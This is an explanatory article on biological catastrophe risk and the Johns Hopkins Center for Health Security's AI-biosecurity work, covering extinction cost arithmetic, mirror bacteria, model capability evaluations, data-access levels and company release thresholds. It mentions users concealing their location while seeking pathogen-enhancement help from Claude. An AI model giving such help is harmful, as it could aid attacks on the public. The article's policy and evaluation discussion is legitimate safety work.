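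The table below applies the 2017 formula to these figures and keeps the formula's other assumptions, including the 1 percent reduction in extinction risk. It treats each forecast as the risk for one century, and all of the risk in Ord's forecast as extinction risk.

| Source of estimate | Chance per century | Cost per life-year, future people included | Cost per life-year, 7 billion people only |
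|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | 2% | $0.125 | $3,600 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $0.9 million to $45 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $0.5 million to $1.4 million |
| Ord | 3.3% | $0.08 | $2,200 |
| Tournament experts | 1.01% | $0.25 | $7,100 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.012% | $21 | $600,000 |
| Illustrative pandemic, 150 million deaths | 10% | $1,700 | $1,700 |

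Even with Ord's estimate, extinction is not the better target if only people alive today count. The assumed 10 percent chance of the pandemic may be low. According to Williams, the forecasters most often put the historical rate of natural pandemics that kill more than 1 percent of humanity at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year, which would imply a 20 to 24 percent chance by 2100. Most then gave lower estimates, partly because medicine has improved.

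Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, distrusted numerical forecasts, so in 2025 they instead tried to describe how an AI system could kill every human being using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that no such scenario would hold up. They judged extinction by pandemic plausible but immensely difficult to bring about. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle, which eight years of argument have not removed, is that isolated communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening.

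### Two objections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of the longtermists' framework but thinks their calculations are wrong. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that they focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period, ignore background risk, and neglect population dynamics. In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he adds that the usual estimates of existential biological risk, 1 to 3.3 percent by 2100, are too high, and that many experts in biosecurity and public health share his skepticism.

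Background risk matters because preventing one extinction gains little if another soon follows. The 2017 paper assumes humanity has 1.6 million years left, but a species with a 2 percent risk of extinction per century would last only about 5,000 years on average. That shorter lifespan cuts the life-years at stake from 10^16 to 5 × 10^13 and raises the survey-based cost per life-year from $0.125 to $25, still far below $1,700. The objection is stronger when the risk from pathogens is small and the risk from everything else is large. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012 percent for pathogens and a total risk of 20 percent per century from all causes, the cost is about $42,000.

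A longtermist can answer that the danger may pass. If there is a 1 percent chance that humanity survives this period and then lives out its 1.6 million years, the $42,000 falls to about $2,000, close to the figure for the pandemic. The disagreement is then about how safe the distant future will be, which is even harder to estimate than the chance of a pandemic.

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question the assumption that humanity recovers from any catastrophe short of extinction. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), they grant that future people count equally and examine what standard economic models predict after a catastrophe. If resources limit the population, survivors have more land and other resources per person, so they have more children and the population recovers. But if social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would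 have had anyway, and the population stays smaller forever. In another common model, wages rise after a disaster, so parents give up more income for time spent on children, and population losses above about 13 percent grow over time.

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the illustrative pandemic kills 2 percent of humanity and the population stays 2 percent smaller for all of the paper's 1.6 million years. The loss is then 2 × 10^14 life-years, and the cost of saving a life-year falls from $1,700 to about 6 cents, half the survey-based figure for extinction. It is hard to believe that the effects of one pandemic would last that long. Extinction is permanent by definition, whereas a permanent drop in population depends on how many children people choose to have in the very distant future. Alexandrie and Eden claim only that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective, which seems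 right.

### Where the two camps overlap

The Center has never chosen between the two approaches. After Crystal Watson's 2018 talk, a listener asked whether 150 million deaths would bring the other 6.85 billion people to the brink. Watson replied that the world had been resilient to pandemics of that size before, then distinguished risks that could derail humanity from those that might end it.

Jaime Yassif, who ran biosecurity grants at the Open Philanthropy Project and later worked at NTI, has used definitions from both sides. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, her 2017 commentary on the Center's paper, focused on pandemics that could kill more than 100 million people, and also included agents that damage fertility. In *Global catastrophic biological risks*, written for NTI in 2021, she and Chris Isaac set the threshold at damage to civilization so great that it would "undermine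 its long-term potential", which is close to the longtermists' definition of an existential risk. NTI's web page on the subject follows this wording with a list of harms to governments, economies and international relations that closely resembles the Center's. In 2023 Yassif and colleagues referred instead to civilization's long-term survival.

In *Biosecurity, longtermism, and global catastrophic biological risks* (2021), Yassif also urged biosecurity specialists to work with longtermists to prevent laboratory accidents and discourage states from developing biological weapons.

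Funding also connects the camps. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy, which the Longterm Wiki lists under its present name, Coefficient Giving, recommended a three-year, $16 million grant to the Center. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the Center planned to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on general health security. The funder found this reasonable because stopping a catastrophe takes many of the same systems as stopping a smaller outbreak. It also observed that the Center seemed to give catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. According to NTI's biography of Yassif, her grants at Open Philanthropy supported the development of Clade X and the new discussion of GCBRs.

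Open Philanthropy's grant came to about $5.3 million a year, which it estimated would raise the Center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. A single funder with a strong interest in catastrophic risk would therefore supply roughly two thirds of the Center's income. Open Philanthropy argued that this would make the Center more independent, since it had relied heavily on government contracts. The grant did reduce the Center's dependence on government, but it made the Center dependent on Open Philanthropy instead. The Center nonetheless published a definition that does not mention extinction, so Open Philanthropy does not appear to have dictated the wording. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $10 million in 2023.

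The practical proposals overlap as well. Millett and Snyder-Beattie favor diagnostics that can detect unknown pathogens and vaccine methods that manufacturers can adapt quickly, much as the Center did after Clade X. They also want to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. Some of their ideas are more specific to extreme cases, including an experiment that would pay people to avoid catching influenza for a year while they kept essential services such as power and sanitation running.

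### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 the Center's director, Tom Inglesby, and his colleague Jaspreet Pannu joined 36 other scientists in warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made entirely of mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that such bacteria might evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species, including humans, and irreversible spread through the environment. Nobody can make these organisms yet, and two of the scientists estimated in Think Global Health that doing so would take 10 to 30 years.

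The warning does not predict human extinction, and the Center's statement about it (2024) quotes Inglesby on the potential for "extraordinary mortality". The authors expect that no countermeasure could stop the spread, so the scenario fits the 2017 definition well, except perhaps for the word "sudden". It also weakens the usual reassurance about remote populations, because even a community that refuses visitors cannot easily keep out something that lives in soil and wild animals.

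Better hospitals and faster vaccines, the basis of the $250 billion calculation, would offer little protection against mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create them and that funders refuse to pay for research with that goal. They would not restrict most research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine. Most of the group were skeptical at first, and some had spent years working toward creating mirror organisms.

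## The Center's work on AI and biosecurity

The Center wants governments to find out what certain AI models can do before developers release them. Inglesby and Pannu took a similar approach to mirror bacteria when they wanted scientists to stop years before anyone could make the dangerous organism. The Center calls the convergence of AI and biotechnology AIxBio. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, work mainly with text and can advise almost anyone. Biological AI models, which include biological design tools, learn from data such as genetic sequences, and their users are mostly scientists.

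On its web page *AIxBio*, the Center names two harms from AI that governments should address "at a minimum". The first is making it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. The second is substantially helping someone create new variants of pathogens or entirely new biological agents. Both count only if the result could start a pandemic in people, or the equivalent in animals or plants. The Center includes AI that may be able to cause these harms in the near to medium term, and AI that could do so only in combination with other tools.

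This threshold keeps some of the breadth of the 2017 definition, since a crop disease that infects no people could qualify. But it is based on what a model can do rather than on an event, which suits regulators because they have to decide about a model before any outbreak occurs. They also don't have to judge whether the world could control the outbreak, which made the 2017 definition so hard to apply.

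The AI threshold is looser than the GCBR standard about severity and stricter about contagion. The 2009 influenza pandemic fell far short of a GCBR, yet a model that greatly helped someone start a pandemic like it would cross the AI threshold. A large anthrax attack on a city, one of the Center's examples in 2017, falls outside the two harms because anthrax does not spread from person to person.

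### Deciding what to test for

The Center set out its reasoning in a June 2024 preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued that testers should ask whether a model makes a large-scale outbreak meaningfully more likely, whatever its user intends. Early studies had mostly examined whether an LLM helped people plan a biological attack. According to the preprint, that question is ambiguous, misses some of the danger, and is hard to apply to models that don't work with text.

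They also wanted to test models for general capabilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. This continues the Center's 2018 argument against relying on lists of dangerous agents. AI strengthens that argument because it may help create agents that aren't on any list.

The peer-reviewed version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, appeared in May 2025 and concentrates on biological models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues give examples of worrying capabilities, only one of which scientists had fully realized and validated. Testing for these capabilities carries its own risks, because the surest way to find out whether a biological design works is to make it. Pannu and colleagues therefore want tests that use harmless substitutes.

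Concentrating on pandemics may mean neglecting smaller attacks, which are more likely. Pannu and colleagues accept that their priorities differ from those of traditional biosafety, which focuses more on common but less serious accidents. They argue that agents that don't spread are "self-limited", while a pandemic can overwhelm hospitals and force governments into severe containment measures. They add that testing a model for every conceivable misuse would take a lot of effort. This is a good reason to test for pandemic risks first, but a weaker reason to test for nothing else. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people but frightened a whole country. The words "at a minimum" allow for rules about such attacks, though the Center's main papers contain little about what those rules should be.

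Human extinction is not part of the threshold. The AIxBio page uses the word "extinct" only to describe viruses. Neither the 2025 paper nor Pannu's December 2025 testimony to Congress, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, mentions human extinction. The 2024 preprint comes closest, saying that there may be little chance to stop a large-scale harm once it begins, "with potential global impact for all inhabitants". That is closer to the 2017 idea of an event beyond collective control than to anything in the longtermist literature.

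### Compulsory tests for a few models

In August 2024 the Center's researchers proposed legislation in *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu et al., 2024) that would let a US federal agency evaluate certain biological AI models before release and impose safety measures if necessary. The rules would cover models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of computing, for example more than 10^26 operations, and models that use less computing but are trained on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. Private companies would have to comply as well as government-funded scientists. Officials would presume that models should be open.

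By then 175 people, including Anita Cicero of the Center, had signed a set of voluntary commitments on AI and biological design, according to TIME. But Cicero and her co-authors thought the commitments were not enough. They pointed out that governments don't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to keep live Ebola virus safe. An American law would also have covered much of the field. Of the 59 publications on biological models that they examined, 58 percent had an author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing.

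That November, the Center's researchers and colleagues at RAND made a broader version of the case in *Nature*. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) described how Los Alamos National Laboratory was testing whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks. They said this was one of only a handful of such efforts, and urged governments to decide faster which risks matter most and what an adequate test would be.

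In comments to the US AI Safety Institute, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) broadly accepted the institute's definition of chemical and biological AI models, but warned that the definition included many models that could not cause pandemic-scale harm and would not need safety measures.

### Five levels of data

Early evidence suggests that a model becomes worse at tasks involving dangerous viruses if its developer leaves out the relevant data. This protects little if anyone else can obtain the same data, so in 2025 the Center's researchers proposed controls on the data themselves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), first presented at an AI conference in late 2025, gives the details. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the idea in *Science*. In March 2026 the Center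 published a related report by Allison Berke, *Risk-Based Categorization and Governance of Biological Data in AI Systems*.

The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover data from which a model could learn progressively more about what makes viruses dangerous, and the controls become stricter at each level. The proposal focuses mainly on newly created data that are not yet generally available to AI developers.

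For the most sensitive data, they favor "trusted research environments". Approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that have passed a check can leave. Health researchers already use this approach for patient records, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England, but not for very large AI training runs. Pannu told Axios that the concern was not with off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Moritz Hanke, also of the Center, told Euronews (2026) that limiting sensitive data to legitimate researchers might be one of the most promising options, because developers around the world release biological models openly.

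The levels depend on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to a task to become good at it. The authors admit that this may be wrong. If models can learn enough from ordinary data, the levels will need revision.

Data controls could also slow useful research, especially in an emergency. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the proposal but raises this problem. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. In the first few weeks, however, scientists badly need data and may not know whether the outbreak is significant. The summer wave of the 1918 influenza, for example, looked mild. The exemption would work better if it took effect automatically at the first sign of an unexplained outbreak. Officials could restore the limits later.

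*Virologist Opinions* raises a more general worry, that badly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without reducing the risk much. Pannu answers that scientists already accept limits on access to medical and genetic records, and still do rigorous work with them. The comparison is fair for researchers at rich universities, but probably less so for a small laboratory in a poor country, which may find it hard to get approval.

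### Reviewing models before anyone builds them

Safeguards usually come after a developer has built a model, when changes are expensive. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models, of which fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards against misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can withdraw them. The Center's team therefore wants a review before development begins, in five steps:

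1. Decide whether the model needs a review. It does if the developer can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability, or plans to train it on data from levels 1 to 4.
2. Assess the risks, including how far the model would go beyond existing ones and how openly the developer intends to release it.
3. Assess the benefits, and ask whether a safer method could achieve them.
4. Combine the two assessments into an overall judgment.
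5. Recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as restricting access to verified users. As a last resort, recommend that nobody build the model.

This suits biological models better than LLMs, because many biological models have a narrow purpose that the developer knows from the start. It works less well for broad biological models, whose abilities are harder to foresee. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the same difficulty in setting guardrails for AI generally.

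The first step looks like the weakest. At a university, the scientist in charge would have to flag the project, and Hanke and colleagues admit that some may keep quiet to protect their funding. Funders could catch some of these projects but may lack the expertise. No scoring system exists yet, so two reviewers might reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Hanke and colleagues suggest at least two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymous register of past decisions. They would begin with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory for models with pandemic potential if the process proves useful. They acknowledge that slow or inconsistent compulsory reviews could drive developers to countries with weaker oversight.

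### What governments and companies have adopted

In the December 2025 testimony, which gave personal views, Pannu asked Congress for five things:

- Authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to define which biological models pose a risk to society.
- Resources for CAISI to track the benefits and risks of LLMs, AI agents and laboratory robots.
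- A White House framework for controls on biological data.
- Attention to AI-designed agents in the new biosafety rules of the National Institutes of Health.
- A law on gene synthesis, the business of making physical genetic material from a digital sequence.

Most existing safeguards are voluntary. Several leading AI companies promised in 2023 to test their models for biological risks, and CAISI works with some of these companies. Pannu told Congress that biological models had not received the same treatment. Some developers of biological models have excluded sensitive data from training. More than 30 leading gene synthesis companies have committed to screening orders and customers, but no federal law requires them to.

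An October 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest biological models, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A May 2025 order called for new rules on gene synthesis within 90 days, but they had not been issued when Pannu testified in December. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a stronger system of AI evaluations, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*. The Center published a biosecurity guide to the plan in August. Europe's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research. In their 2026 paper, Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirements anywhere to reduce the misuse of biological models.

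The voluntary measures are hard to credit to the Center, because several are older than its papers. But its agenda seems to have become fairly standard among American specialists. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) organize the prevention chapter of their Harvard report, *Deterrence by Resilience*, around general-purpose AI, biological data, biological AI tools, and gene synthesis and laboratories, a list close to Pannu's.

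### Where AI companies set their thresholds

AI companies set their own thresholds for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. When Pannu and colleagues surveyed 12 developers in March 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specific ones. OpenAI had four risk levels, from low to critical. A model was critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, gave anyone meaningfully better help in creating a known one, or could, with the right equipment, create a threat from start to finish without human involvement. Anthropic's test was whether non-experts answered weapons-related questions over 25 percent more accurately with the model than with Google alone. If they did, the company had to consult experts.

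| Standard | What it judges | How much harm | Agents that don't spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center's 2017 definition | An event | A disaster beyond collective control | Included if the damage is wide enough |
| The Center's AIxBio page | An AI model or tool | A pandemic in people, animals or plants | Outside the two priority harms |
| OpenAI, March 2024 | An AI model | "Highly dangerous" for new threats, no scale for known ones | Included |
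| Anthropic, March 2024 | People's answers with a model's help | No scale | Unclear, because the questions are secret |

The Center's researchers thought OpenAI's wording was a step toward testing capabilities, while Anthropic's seemed to focus only on weapons. Their own threshold differs mainly in that it depends on whether the harm could spread, whereas the companies focused chiefly on who would gain the ability to cause it. A chatbot that helped a novice make a known poison could count as critical under OpenAI's wording without crossing the Center's threshold.

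Both companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Thousands of deaths is far below the Center's informal benchmark for a GCBR, the 50 to 100 million deaths of the 1918 influenza pandemic. This definition partly addresses the concern about smaller attacks, at least for LLMs, but it doesn't cover biological models from universities, which rarely have any framework.

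### Whether AI helps people cause harm

Early evidence was reassuring. In two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024, people playing attackers did not plan significantly better with an LLM than with a search engine. In one, experts using GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available science did not support the popular fears. It also recommended paying more attention to specialized biological models, as the Center does.

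Those studies tested models that are now several generations old. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, and models matched or exceeded experts on some of them. Major AI companies already use the benchmark before releasing models. Pannu told Congress that some LLMs had outperformed expert virologists on a test of their own field, and that code written by models for laboratory equipment had worked in a real laboratory. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes LLMs as able to give "meaningful technical guidance" on engineering pathogens.

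Some people are also asking for such help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude how to enhance pathogens or toxins. The cases don't show that any of these attempts succeeded.

The main evidence on biological models is what scientists have made with them. Pannu cited working viruses with AI-designed genomes, which infect bacteria, not people. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building several layers of defense before anyone proves the danger with a weapon.

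None of this measures how many more people could cause an outbreak with AI than without it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, the answer depends on the model, the user's expertise, access to laboratories and the quality of screening. The review also cautions against confusing what a model can do with what anyone intends or could carry out. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because their access varies by company and, according to SecureBio, companies often decide what the tests cover. As of late 2026, it is difficult to maintain that an LLM adds nothing to a search engine, but how much it helps someone with neither training nor a laboratory is still disputed.

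### AI as a defense

The Center also wants governments to use AI against outbreaks. Under the 2017 definition, better defenses can keep an outbreak from becoming a GCBR. Three of the six 2026 publications on the AIxBio page are about strengthening defenses, including one on medical countermeasures and one on genomic surveillance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* supports this emphasis, arguing that indiscriminate limits on AI would sacrifice tools that protect people. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's solutions as to its threats.

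In the most detailed account, Pannu testified that AI could detect outbreaks earlier by combining people's searches for symptoms with data from wastewater and wearable devices. It could also help engineers develop better filters for reusable respirators and help hospitals manage beds and staff. Pannu doubts that companies will do enough of this on their own, because the market rewards it too little, and wants the government to invest.

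The uses of AI that Pannu lists for medical countermeasures are mostly logistical, such as forecasting demand, managing stockpiles and scheduling production lines. These may matter as much as designing a new vaccine. In Clade X, the company with a promising vaccine could not make nearly enough of it.
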